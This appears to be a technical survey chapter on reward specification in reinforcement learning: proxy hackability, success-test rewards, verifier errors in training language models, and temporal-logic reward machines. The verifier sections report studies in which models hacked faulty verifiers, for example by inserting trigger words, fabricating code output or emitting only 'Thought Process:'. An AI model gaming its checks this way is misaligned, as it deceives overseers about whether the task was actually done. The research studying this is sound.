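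### Discounting can scramble the lower ranks

Bowling and colleagues' theorem allows the discount to vary from step to step, whereas reinforcement learning usually fixes a single γ. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adapts the fifth axiom to a fixed discount. Pitis showed in 2019 that fixing the discount can greatly affect how a reward function ranks suboptimal policies.

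Pitis's example is an endless walk along a cliff with a low, a middle and a high path. The walker can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. Pitis assigns a utility of 100 to walking on the low path forever, 50 to staying on the high path and 0 to staying on the middle one. He also assigns utilities to several routes that descend. He works out the rewards that, for γ = 0.9, give the best route from each path its correct utility. Under those rewards, staying on the high path has a value of −30 and staying on the middle path −20. The best route is still correct, but staying on the middle path now ranks above staying on the high path. The same reversal happens for every fixed γ below 1.

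Pitis proves that a reward function with the correct optimal utilities exists when the preferences satisfy his seven axioms and an optimal policy exists. Four of the axioms are versions of von Neumann and Morgenstern's. The others require Alice to be indifferent between policies that behave identically, to keep her ranking of plans after she takes the first action, and to give less and less weight to the distant future. Together, the axioms lead to a reward and a discount that both depend on the state and action. The discount may exceed 1 at some steps, as long as it shrinks distant utilities in the long run.

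Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh get a similar result by adding one axiom, memorylessness, to the four classical ones. It requires that Alice's comparison of two futures not depend on what came before. Each step then has a reward and a positive multiplier for everything that follows. A stronger axiom, additivity, sets all the multipliers to 1, so the utility of a trajectory is a plain sum of rewards. If only the starting and final states matter, as in chess but not in gymnastics, this utility is φ(final state) − φ(starting state) for some function φ. Undiscounted potential-based shaping adds a total of the same form to a return.

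### Proxies that never mislead

The axioms show when a suitable reward function exists. In practice a designer has usually written one already and wants to know whether it could lead her astray. Skalse and colleagues treat her reward function as a proxy r̂ for a true reward r that represents what she wants. The pair is hackable on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ with

U_r̂(π′) > U_r̂(π) and U_r(π′) < U_r(π).

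A proxy and a true reward are unhackable if switching policies can never raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. This seems weaker than requiring the same ranking, because the proxy may give equal returns to two policies whose true returns differ, or the reverse. For example, a proxy that gives every policy the same return is unhackable but useless.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both other rooms.

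The two-room proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans only the attic earns more under the proxy than one that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time (1 against 0.5), but it earns less under the true reward (1 against 1.5).

Skalse and colleagues prove a general result for the set of all randomised policies. If neither reward gives every policy the same utility, the pair is unhackable only if the two rewards rank all policies identically, so allowing ties does not help the designer.

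The reason is that utility is linear in the occupancy measure, so each reward defines a direction in the space of visit counts. Policies can differ only along some dimensions of that space. Let d and d̂ be the parts of the true and proxy directions that lie in those dimensions, scaled to length 1. If d and d̂ differ, consider a step along v = d − d̂:

d · v = 1 − d · d̂ > 0 and d̂ · v = d · d̂ − 1 < 0.

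The step raises true utility and lowers proxy utility. Randomised policies fill a solid region, so a small enough step in this direction from any policy inside the region leads to another policy. A reversal is therefore unavoidable unless d and d̂ are the same, in which case the rankings are the same too.

The theorem still applies if we consider only policies within some small distance of the highest return, or only nearly deterministic ones, because each of these sets contains a solid region. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) uses the theorem to show that, in general, no single reward can represent a strict priority of one reward over another. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the theorem again by comparing the gradients of the two utilities, and extends it to agents that plan with an inaccurate model of their environment.

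For finite sets of policies, however, including the set of all deterministic policies in a finite environment, Skalse and colleagues prove that every reward has an unhackable partner that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. Their proof gradually changes one reward into another that ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order, so the two policies must tie before their order reverses.

The driving example shows this tie. Suppose the true reward has a crash value of −600 and drivers' arrival probabilities are whole percentages. Making the crash penalty heavier leaves the ranking unchanged until the crash value reaches −990, where parking ties with the driver who arrives on 99% of trips. The true reward ranks that driver above parking, so the two rankings differ, but they never put two policies in opposite orders. If the arrival probability could take any value, even the slightest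 change in the penalty would reverse the order of parking and some drivers, because it would move the break-even probability, about 0.9836 at −600, past those drivers.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* makes a small correction to the finite theorem by requiring that the occupancy measures not all lie on one line. In the charging-dock example they all do, so every reward that isn't constant favours either going or waiting.

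### A separating reward can be hackable

Suppose again that Alice accepts only policies that arrive safely on at least 99% of trips, and that a crash value of −990 represents her full preferences. She trains the car with a crash value of −50, and it can follow one of three policies.

| Policy | Passes? | Proxy utility, crash −50 | True utility, crash −990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives perfectly | Yes | 10 | 10 |
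| Stays parked | No | 0 | 0 |
| Crashes on one trip in ten | No | 4 | −90 |

The proxy is a separating reward, since it gives the only acceptable policy the highest utility. It is also hackable, because a car that switches from parking to reckless driving raises its proxy utility by 4 and lowers its true utility by 90.

How much this matters depends on what Alice does with failing policies. If she trains the car in a simulator and discards every policy that misses the threshold, the reversal does no harm, except that it may lengthen training. It matters if the car learns on real roads, if she has to use whatever policy she has when the budget runs out, or if conditions change so that no acceptable policy is available. It also matters if she takes a rising return as evidence of progress before the car reaches the threshold.

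An unhackable proxy need not be a separating reward, either. The two-room proxy is unhackable on the deterministic policies. But if the cleaning robot's owner accepts only a completely clean house, the proxy doesn't separate successful policies from failing ones, because it gives a reward of 2 whether or not the robot cleans the kitchen.

### Whether full agreement is too strict

If we treat a reward for a narrow task, such as washing dishes, as a proxy for everything its designer values, the theorem on randomised policies implies that the reward is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as those values do. Skalse and colleagues draw this conclusion but concede that their definition is "arguably too strict". Under it, a reward can be hackable even if no hacking ever occurs. For example, a policy that ignored the dishes and solved climate change would count as evidence of hackability,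 though an agent is very unlikely to find that policy while learning to wash dishes.

They suggest ignoring reversals in which the true utilities differ by less than some tolerance ε. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses a similar tolerance for errors in an agent's model of its environment, but counts a reversal only if the utilities differ by more than ε under both models. That works when both models use the same reward scale. Applying the same rule to a proxy would be risky because a proxy's scale is arbitrary. With ε = 5, the rule would ignore the switch from parking to reckless driving because the proxy gain is only 4, even though the true loss is 90.

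Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reject unhackability as "clearly too restrictive" and do not compare every pair of policies. They start from a base policy, such as typical human driving. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits, which excludes rewards that are not sensible stand-ins, such as the negative of the true reward. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces a policy with lower true utility than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this weaker definition to prove that its repaired rewards are not hackable.

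This definition fits how designers work, since they usually write a reward with some ordinary range of behaviour in mind. But whether a trained policy counts as reward hacking depends heavily on the base policy. On the icy road, the car that maximises the −50 reward has a true utility of −40. If the base policy drives every day and crashes on one trip in ten, its true utility is −90, so training has raised true utility and no hacking has occurred. If the base policy drives equally badly but only one day in ten, its true utility is −9, and the same trained car counts as reward hacking.

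## Defining the task by a success test

Comparing policies takes many judgements, and Alice may not be able to make them all. With a success test, she only has to judge whether each attempt accomplished the task. A reward function is adequate if optimising it leads to behaviour that passes this test.

### Judging success without pricing it

People can often tell whether an attempt succeeded even when they can't say how much each thing that went right or wrong should count. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a two-armed robot to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. An espresso attempt succeeds if the robot completes every step within 200 seconds without a critical mistake, such as spilling the coffee. Anyone watching can apply this test, but it is much harder to say how many seconds of delay would be as bad as a spill. Someone writing a reward function with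 separate terms for speed and spills would have to decide that.

A success test also keeps its meaning when the environment changes. "The parcel arrived undamaged" means the same on any road, but the crash penalty that separated good driving from bad depended on which policies the road allowed. Because the test is independent of the reward, Alice can also use it to catch a bad reward. If the return rises while fewer attempts succeed, the reward is faulty.

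As with a return threshold, the drawback is that all failures count the same. To prefer a parked car to a crashed one, Alice would need a second test for crashes.

### Tests of attempts and tests of policies

A predicate on trajectories gives a verdict on one attempt. Write S(τ) = 1 if the trajectory τ succeeds and S(τ) = 0 if it fails. A policy usually produces both kinds, so it has a success probability

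p(π) = Σ_τ P(τ | π) S(τ),

where P(τ | π) is the probability that the policy π produces τ.

A predicate on policies gives a verdict on the whole distribution of attempts. "Succeeds with probability at least 0.9" is an example. No single trajectory can meet or miss this standard, and a policy can meet it even though some of its attempts fail. (How many attempts Alice must watch before she can be confident is a statistical matter.)

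Some predicates on policies combine several tests of trajectories, and these are harder to turn into a reward. Suppose Alice requires the car to arrive on at least 90% of trips and to crash on at most 1%. Let arriving earn 1, staying parked 0 and crashing −c. Consider a policy that arrives on 90% of trips and crashes on 1%, which just passes. It has to outscore a policy that arrives on 89% and never crashes, and also one that arrives on 98% and crashes on 2%:

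0.90 − 0.01c > 0.89, so c < 1,

0.90 − 0.01c > 0.98 − 0.02c, so c > 8.

No value of c satisfies both. Each half of Alice's requirement is a threshold, but a single crash penalty sets how many arrivals offset one crash, and her rule includes no such rate.

### One point for success

With only one test, the obvious reward works well. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, give a reward of 1 when the agent completes the task and 0 at every other step. After a success the agent moves to a terminal state and earns nothing more. Without discounting, the return of a trajectory is then S(τ), and so

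U(π) = Σ_τ P(τ | π) S(τ) = p(π).

A policy's utility is its probability of success. Every policy that succeeds at least 90% of the time has a utility of at least 0.9, and every other policy has less, so this is a separating reward. The same holds for any other pass mark, so Alice can raise hers from 90% to 99% without changing the reward. A regret of 0.05 means a success rate five percentage points below the best available.

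The agent must be able to collect the reward only once per attempt, or it may prefer to collect it repeatedly, like the circling bicycle. The current state, action and next state must also show whether the attempt has succeeded. The robot that has to check both gates meets this condition only if its state records which gate it has already checked.

### What discounting does to the order

Reinforcement learning algorithms usually discount future rewards, so a success at step T counts as γᵀ instead of 1. Utility then becomes the average over all attempts, with failures counted as 0, and depends on both how often and how quickly a policy succeeds.

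Take γ = 0.99 and two policies. The first succeeds 95% of the time, always after 100 steps. The second succeeds 60% of the time, always after 20 steps. Their utilities are

0.95 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.35 and 0.60 × 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.49.

With a pass mark of 90%, the failing policy scores higher than the passing one. At γ = 0.99, an extra 80 steps multiplies the value of a success by 0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 0.45, so the slower policy would have to succeed more than twice as often to compensate. The passing policy scores higher only if γ is above about 0.994. Tsao and colleagues use 0.99 in most of their simulated experiments and 0.97 on a real robot. At 0.97, the reliable policy would score about 0.05 and the unreliable one about 0.33.

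The two coin-tossing robots from earlier show the same effect. With γ = 1/2, they had equal utilities. Without discounting, each robot's utility equals its chance of ever reaching the dock, which is 1 for the robot that keeps tossing and 2/3 for the one that tosses once.

A reward that the agent can earn only once doesn't need a discount. If the algorithm requires one anyway, the designer can let every attempt run for the same number of steps H and give the reward at the end. Every success then earns the same γᴴ, so ranking policies by expected return still ranks them by success probability. If Alice cares about speed, she can add a deadline to the test, as Amin and colleagues do.

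### A penalty for each step and for failure

Amin and colleagues also reward speed. Their robot receives −1 at every step before the last, then 0 at the last step if the attempt succeeded or −C if it failed, with no discounting. They describe C only as a large constant chosen to give failed episodes low values. People label each attempt as a success or failure.

An attempt that ends after T steps has a return of −T if it succeeds and −T − C if it fails. Let M be the length of the longest possible success and m the length of the shortest possible failure. The worst success scores −M and the best failure −m − C, so every successful trajectory outscores every failed one exactly when

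C > M − m.

A penalty equal to M is therefore enough, as long as failing takes at least one step. The robot's controller runs at 50 steps per second and the tasks have time limits of 200 to 600 seconds, so M is between 10,000 and 30,000 if each control step counts as a step of the episode. If failed attempts always run to the time limit, any positive penalty is enough.

This condition is not enough to put policies in the right order. A policy with success probability p and an average length of E[T] has utility

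U(π) = −E[T] − C(1 − p).

Suppose no attempt lasts more than 500 steps and C is 1,000. Every success then scores at least −500 and every failure less than −1,000. Now compare a policy that succeeds 90% of the time and takes 200 steps with one that succeeds 85% of the time and takes 100 steps:

−200 − 1,000 × 0.10 = −300,

−100 − 1,000 × 0.15 = −250.

If the pass mark is 90%, the policy that fails gets the higher reward. Each percentage point of success adds as much reward as saving C/100 steps, or ten steps here. The second policy's success rate is five points lower, which is equivalent to adding 50 steps, but it takes 100 fewer steps. The reward ranks the two policies correctly only if C is greater than 100/0.05 = 2,000.

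More generally, suppose every acceptable policy succeeds more often than every failing one by at least δ, and their average lengths differ by at most M. Then any penalty above M/δ separates the policies. With a limit of 10,000 steps and a difference of one percentage point, any penalty above 1,000,000 is enough, which is a hundred times the penalty needed to separate trajectories. If there are faster failing policies with success rates arbitrarily close to the pass mark, no finite penalty is large enough.

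Whether the reversal is a fault depends on the task. Amin and colleagues report throughput, the number of successes per hour, alongside the success rate. In the example, the first policy achieves 4.5 successes per 1,000 steps and the second 8.5, if each attempt starts as soon as the last one ends. The second policy may well be better for folding shirts, where a failure does little harm, but probably not for carrying glassware. In the robot experiments, the two measures improved together. Training more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate on varied laundry and espresso.

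### Progress rewards that keep success optimal

Tsao and colleagues compute shaping rewards from past attempts, whereas designers often choose them by trial and error. For each step of the episode, let w⁺(s, a) be the share of past successes in which the robot took action a in state s at that step, and let w⁻(s, a) be the same share for past failures. The shaping reward is proportional to log(w⁺/w⁻), limited to the range from −b to b. It is positive when w⁺ exceeds w⁻ and equals −b when w⁺ is zero.

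The bonuses aren't potential-based shaping, so the invariance theorem for potentials doesn't cover them. Tsao and colleagues prove that, if transitions are deterministic, any policy that maximises the success reward plus the bonuses also maximises the success reward alone. The proof works backwards from the end of the episode. Suppose n steps remain. If success is out of reach, no past success can have passed through this state at this point, or through any state that follows, so the robot collects −b at each step, or −nb in total. If success is within reach, a trajectory that succeeds earns 1 plus bonuses that total at least −nb. That is at least 1 more than the robot earns when success is out of reach, however large b is, so a reward-maximising trajectory succeeds whenever it can. A discount wouldn't change this, because a success would still add a positive amount.

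Random transitions change this, because the robot may then face a choice between a 90% and an 80% chance of success. The better option's advantage is only 0.1, which the bonuses can outweigh. Tsao and colleagues nevertheless found that the bonuses sped up learning on real robots, whose transitions are not strictly deterministic.

The theorem also applies only to the best trajectories. In an episode of 100 steps with b = 0.1, a robot that succeeds at the last step by a route it has never tried scores 1 − 100 × 0.1 = −9. A robot that follows a familiar successful route for 90 steps and then fails could score as much as 90 × 0.1 − 10 × 0.1 = 8. So the theorem guarantees only that every optimal policy is acceptable, which is the weakest of the return-threshold conditions. It does not guarantee that the combined reward separates successful policies from failing ones.

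### When a program checks the answer

Success tests are now a standard way to train language models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model is the policy and its response to a question is the trajectory. A program called a verifier compares the final answer with a known one, or runs the model's code against tests, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. When a simple program can't check the response, another language model acts as the verifier.

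Verifiers make mistakes. Let α be the true-positive rate, the probability that the verifier accepts a correct response, and β the false-positive rate, the probability that it accepts a wrong one. If the policy is correct with probability p, its expected reward is

αp + β(1 − p) = β + (α − β)p.

If α and β are the same for all policies and α is greater than β, expected reward rises linearly with p, so the verifier ranks policies as a perfect one would. With α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, for example, a pass mark of 0.9 on true success becomes 0.82 on expected reward, and differences between policies shrink by a fifth. If α equals β, every policy has the same expected reward, and if α is smaller, the order reverses.

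Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive what this means for training with GRPO, a common algorithm that scores each response relative to a group of responses to the same question. Let q be the probability of a wrong response. In their simplified model it changes at the rate

dq/dt = −η (J/σ) q²(1 − q)²,

where η is the learning rate, σ is the standard deviation of the reward and J = α − β. Only J can change the sign. If J is positive, wrong responses die out, and errors merely slow this down. If J is negative, they take over. Rad and colleagues saw the same boundary at J = 0 when they trained a small model to write Python with randomly corrupted rewards.

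Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also trained models to write Python. They reversed test results at random with probability ε, which gives an expected reward of ε + (1 − 2ε)r for a true reward r. When they reversed the results for a whole group of responses together, an eight-billion-parameter model finished within one percentage point of training without noise at noise rates up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%, though the confidence intervals include larger losses.

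Noise lowered the model's score more when it reversed rewards for individual responses than when it reversed them for whole groups at the same rate. At 10%, the best average score was 0.864 with individual reversals, 0.891 with whole-group reversals and 0.900 without noise. The expected reward is the same linear function of p in both noisy cases, so it can't explain the difference. A verifier can therefore make learning harder even when it preserves the order of policies. Plesner and colleagues attribute the difference to the way GRPO rescales rewards within each group.

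### When the policy changes the error rates

Requiring α and β to be the same for all policies is a strong condition. Both are averages over a particular policy's responses, and those responses change during training.

Suppose a verifier accepts every correct response and rejects every wrong one, unless the response contains a certain phrase, in which case it always accepts. At the start of training, the model uses the phrase in 2% of its wrong responses. An audit would find α = 1 and β = 0.02, which looks excellent. Training could then lead to either of two policies:

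| Policy | Correct | α | β | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never uses the phrase | 80% | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Always uses the phrase | 30% | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

The formula β + (α − β)p gives the correct expected reward for each policy, but the two policies are on different lines. The less accurate policy has the higher expected reward when its β exceeds 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. Training raises β because the only wrong responses that earn reward are those with the phrase. Once every response contains the phrase, α = β = 1 and the reward no longer depends on whether the answer is right.

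In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this on sums of decimal numbers, where a program can check every answer exactly. They added a different kind of error to the verifier in each training run, then measured the trained models' true accuracy.

| Error added to the verifier | Accuracy, Qwen3-1.7B | Accuracy, OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 20% of wrong answers | 84.0% | 89.7% |
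| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors did limited harm even at a rate of 50%, because a policy can't learn to cause them. Under the rule that accepted near misses, the false-positive rate rose to almost 1 by about step 50. Nearly every response then received the full reward, and accuracy stopped improving.

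The difference between the two keywords comes from the behaviour that goes with them. Models that learned to say "Certainly" put it in front of ordinary working, which was mostly correct, while those that learned to say "python" wrote code they could not run and made up its output. Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with many three-word triggers and found that two properties largely predicted the outcome: how often the trigger appeared before training, and whether responses containing it tended to be better or worse than average.

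The verifier's initial error rate was a poor predictor of the final results. When Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, the verifier made fewer errors at the start, but the final results were worse. The same faulty verifier can also be harmless to another model. A version of Qwen already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python" during training, so the fault made no difference. Whether a verifier is adequate therefore depends on which policies training can reach.

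Policies can also change α. In one run, the verifier rejected every response in English, which at first included almost all correct answers. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy then improved. A policy can gain reward by avoiding errors that withhold it and by seeking out errors that give unearned reward. This is probably why false rejections mostly delayed learning in these experiments.

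### Errors in real verifiers

Egashira and colleagues introduced their errors deliberately, but the errors of verifiers in actual use also vary with the policy. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) examined programs that check mathematical answers by fixed rules. More than 99% of the answers these programs accepted were right, but on average they accepted only 86% of correct answers, because they failed to recognise equivalent forms. They accepted an even smaller share of correct answers from stronger models, which can solve problems with more complicated answers.

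A verifier that never accepts a wrong answer can still reverse the order of two policies if it rejects correct answers from one more often than from the other. If α is the share of a policy's correct answers that the verifier accepts, a policy that is correct 80% of the time with α = 0.95 gets an average reward of 0.76. A policy that is correct 85% of the time but writes its answers in less familiar forms, with α = 0.86, gets about 0.73.

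Huang and colleagues then had a small language model recheck the answers that the rules had rejected, which raised the trained policy's average benchmark score from 55.0 to 57.3. Next they trained the small model to verify answers. It became more accurate on a fixed set of responses, but during training the policy learned to exploit patterns that the verifier wrongly accepted, and the policy's best score was only 55.6.

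With verifiers that have no reference answer, β tends to rise as the policy improves. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked language models to judge each other's solutions and found that strong models' mistakes are harder to detect than weak models' mistakes. *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), cites one verifier from this work that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weaker model but only 17% from a stronger one. Its β was therefore 0.32 for the weaker model and 0.83 for the stronger one. Even if it accepted every correct answer from the stronger model, α − β would be at most 0.17, so a ten-point gain in true accuracy would raise the expected reward by less than two points. Zhou and colleagues compared different models and did not train any against the verifier, so this doesn't show how far β would rise during training.

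Persistent errors don't always lead to exploitation. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied a widely used set of Python exercises with about three tests each. Some wrong programs pass these tests every time. Zhang trained a small model on 250 of the exercises, using either the original tests or about a hundred newer tests per exercise, with five random seeds for each. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. But on exercises held back from training, models trained with the original tests scored only 0.20 points lower than those trained with the newer ones, and the upper confidence limit for the gap was 0.75.

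An audit of all 2,821 wrongly rewarded programs found that about half contained real bugs. Zhang attributes the other programs' failures on the newer tests to the tests themselves. The false positive rate was as high in the first steps as later, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. So β was above zero but the policy did not raise it, and the result is close to what the fixed-rate formula predicts. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps, so larger models or longer runs might behave differently.

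These results explain most of the apparent conflict between studies that find imperfect verifiers good enough and studies that find them ruinous. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the policy can find an error and reproduce it. In one case they describe, a language model acting as verifier tended to accept responses that opened like reasoning, and after training, 94% of the policy's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". They also warn that the evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most tasks were mathematical.

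Measuring α and β requires comparing the verifier with a better test, and many tasks don't have one. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) says a perfect verifier is unattainable and instead uses leading language models from three companies as reference judges. An error that all three share with the verifier would not show up in the measured rates.

Even a verifier with α = 1 and β = 0 only matches the success test the designer wrote down. A model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning, and whether that counts as success depends on what the designer wanted. Gupta and Joshi give the example of Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Lean can certify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it can't check whether the statement expresses the problem someone meant to pose.

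## Defining the task by a temporal-logic formula

A designer can also write the success test as a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL), a language computer scientists first used to verify that systems behave correctly over time. The reward should then lead to the policies most likely to make the formula true.

### What a formula offers

A formula describes the task without describing the environment. "Reach the goal without crashing first" means the same on a dry road and an icy one, and it contains no crash penalty for Alice to adjust.

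Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, add that anyone can test a trained policy against the formula, however it was trained. The learning algorithm can also take the formula as input before training and use its structure, whereas it usually gets information about a reward function only one step at a time.

An LTL formula combines propositions, which are facts that are true or false at each step, such as "crash" or "goal". Besides the ordinary "not" (¬) and "and" (∧), it can use four operators about time:

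- X a: a is true at the next step.
- F a: a is true now or at some later step.
- G a: a is true now and at every later step.
- a U b: b is true at some step, and a is true at every step before it.

Many standard control tasks have very short formulas in this notation. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, write balancing a pole as G up, and swinging a pendulum up and keeping it there as F G up.

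The formula ¬crash U goal means "avoid the crash until the goal is reached". A car satisfies it by reaching the goal without crashing at any earlier step. A parked car fails, because U requires the car to reach the goal eventually. A car that reaches the goal and then hits the garage wall passes, because the formula places no condition on what happens afterward. If Alice wants to rule out that later crash too, she can write F goal ∧ G ¬crash, which requires the car to reach the goal and never crash. If she would accept a parked car, G ¬crash is enough. A careful reader can spot these differences before training, but it is much harder to see from a crash reward of −50 that a driver who crashes on one trip in ten will outscore a parked car.

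A policy's value under a formula φ is the probability that its trajectory satisfies φ. In the toy driving example, a driver who arrives safely with probability p has value p under ¬crash U goal, and a parked car has value 0. Alice can add her pass mark to the formula. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a version of the logic that includes requirements such as P≥0.99[φ], meaning the policy must satisfy φ with probability at least 0.99.

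The formula itself is independent of the environment, but it relies on a labelling function, which maps each state to the propositions, such as "crash", that are true there. Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, object that a person has to write this function for each environment and task. Even a correct formula can give wrong results if the function contains a mistake, such as not counting a scrape against a parked car as a crash. Krug and Neider replace the labels with conditions on the raw state, such as a range of coordinates. This removes the labelling function but ties the task description to a particular environment again.

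### From a formula to a reward machine

Suppose a robot has to collect a parcel at a depot and then take it to a customer's door, without crashing before it has finished. The formula is

¬crash U (depot ∧ (¬crash U door)).

A reward that depends only on the robot's location can't express this task, because reaching the door should count only if the robot has already been to the depot. Tracking which part of the formula the robot still has to satisfy solves this problem.

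At the start, that is the whole formula. Once the robot reaches the depot, only ¬crash U door remains. Once it then reaches the door, nothing remains, and after a crash on the way, nothing can make the formula true. These four situations are the states of a finite automaton, which changes state as it reads the label of each step. (The table assumes that no step has two labels at once. Steps with no label change nothing.)

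| State | Still required | Next state at the depot | Next state at the door | Next state after a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The whole formula | Collected | Start | Failed |
| Collected | ¬crash U door | Collected | Done | Failed |
| Done | Nothing | Done | Done | Done |
| Failed | Impossible to satisfy | Failed | Failed | Failed |

The designer turns the automaton into a reward machine by attaching a reward to each change of state. Here the reward is 1 for the change from Collected to Done and 0 for everything else. A robot that passes the door, visits the depot and returns to the door goes through the states Start, Start, Collected and Done, and earns its only reward at the end.

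The last step is to combine the machine with the environment into a process called the product, in which each state is a pair of the robot's location and the machine's state. With 50 locations there are 200 pairs. At the same junction, the robot can now turn towards the depot if the machine is in Start and towards the door if it is in Collected. The reward depends only on the current pair, the action and the next pair, so it is a Markov reward on the product, and standard algorithms apply. The learner can also use the machine to compute the reward each step would have earned in the other machine states and learn from all of them at once, as Krug and Neider do.

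If every episode ends and the designer doesn't discount, a policy's utility equals its probability of satisfying the formula. Adalat and colleagues prove this for LTL on finite traces, where a formula describes a finite episode and the reward comes at the end. This is the one-point success reward from the previous section, so it separates acceptable from failing policies at any pass mark. Building the automaton can take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula, but Adalat and colleagues report that existing tools take only milliseconds for the simple formulas people usually write.

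Reward machines can also give different rewards for different achievements, which a formula can't do. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) gives an example in which an agent has to find equipment, then ore, and then take the ore to a market while avoiding traps. The reward is 1 for gold and 1.1 for platinum. The designer is then choosing relative rewards again. These rewards make certain gold better than a 90% chance of platinum, which has an expected reward of 0.99, whether or not the designer considered that choice.

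Rewards for partial progress can even reverse the formula's ranking of policies. Krug and Neider describe an office robot that receives rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for completing three stages in order. A policy that always completes the first two stages but never the third receives 3. A policy that completes all three 20% of the time, and otherwise none, averages 0.2 × 13 = 2.6. The first policy therefore has the higher expected reward, even though only the second ever finishes the task.

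### One reward for every environment

Some tasks have no end. A security robot might have to keep checking two gates for ever, which is written as G F north ∧ G F south. This means that at any time, the robot must still visit each gate at some later time. Tasks defined by LTL formulas like this one belong to a wider class, the ω-regular tasks, which are all the properties of infinite sequences that finite automata can recognise.

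For these tasks, the designer must translate the formula into a reward, usually without knowing the environment's transition probabilities. Alur and colleagues therefore define an optimality-preserving translation as a computable procedure that takes the states, actions, labels and formula and returns a reward specification. Whatever the transition probabilities are, every policy that is optimal under that same reward must satisfy the formula with the highest achievable probability.

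Discounted reward can't rank policies by their probability of success, even for a task as simple as F goal (eventually reach the goal), because it undervalues slow successes. With a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and γ = 0.99, a certain success after 500 steps is worth about 0.007, less than an immediate 10% chance of success. Raising γ to 0.996 corrects the order, but a certain success after 1,000 steps is still worth only 0.02, so slower environments have the same problem.

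Alur and colleagues prove that no other reward avoids the problem. Their proof uses a small environment in which a robot stands at a junction. If it turns left, it reaches the goal with probability p and otherwise reaches a dead end. If it turns right, it enters a waiting room, where at each step it stays with probability q and otherwise moves to the goal.

Suppose a discounted reward works for all values of p and q. When both are 1, turning left always succeeds and turning right never does, so turning left must have a higher return by some margin. If q is instead just below 1, the robot that turns right is certain to reach the goal, but only after a very long wait. With high probability, its first few thousand steps are the same as if it waited for ever, and discounting makes later rewards negligible, so its return hardly changes. If p is also below 1, but close enough to 1 that turning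 left keeps part of its lead, the reward still favours turning left, which now succeeds with probability less than 1, over turning right, which succeeds with probability 1.

The argument does not rely on the reward being Markov, so rewards that depend on the whole history fail too. Alur and colleagues note that a small change to the proof gives the same result for safety tasks such as G ¬crash.

Researchers had been using discounted rewards for LTL for some years before this result. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) recounts that a method from 2014 turned out not to guarantee optimality. Later methods have an adjustable parameter and are correct once it is close enough to 1. Alur and colleagues describe one in which each visit to an accepting state of the automaton ends the run with a small probability 1 − λ, and the agent maximises the probability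 that its run ends this way. If a run keeps returning to accepting states forever, that probability is 1, the highest possible value.

To see how close to 1 is close enough, suppose the robot has to keep visiting a gate for ever and can choose between two roads. The first leads to permanent access with probability 0.8 and otherwise nowhere, so it scores 0.8. The second leads to the gate at once but collapses with probability r after each visit, so the robot is certain to fail in the end. Its score is

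(1 − λ) / (1 − λ + λr).

With λ = 0.99 and r = 0.001, this is 0.91, and the doomed road ranks higher. The order is correct only if λ is above about 0.996, or above about 0.9996 if r is 0.0001. No value of λ gives the correct order for every r, and the designer doesn't know r.

### Averages and a long memory

The alternative is to score a policy by its long-run average reward per step, called the limit-average reward. Delay then doesn't lower the score. If the machine gives a reward of 1 at every step after the robot reaches the goal, a run that succeeds after 500 steps still averages 1 in the limit, so a policy's average reward equals its probability of success. Alur and colleagues use this to translate reachability and safety tasks.

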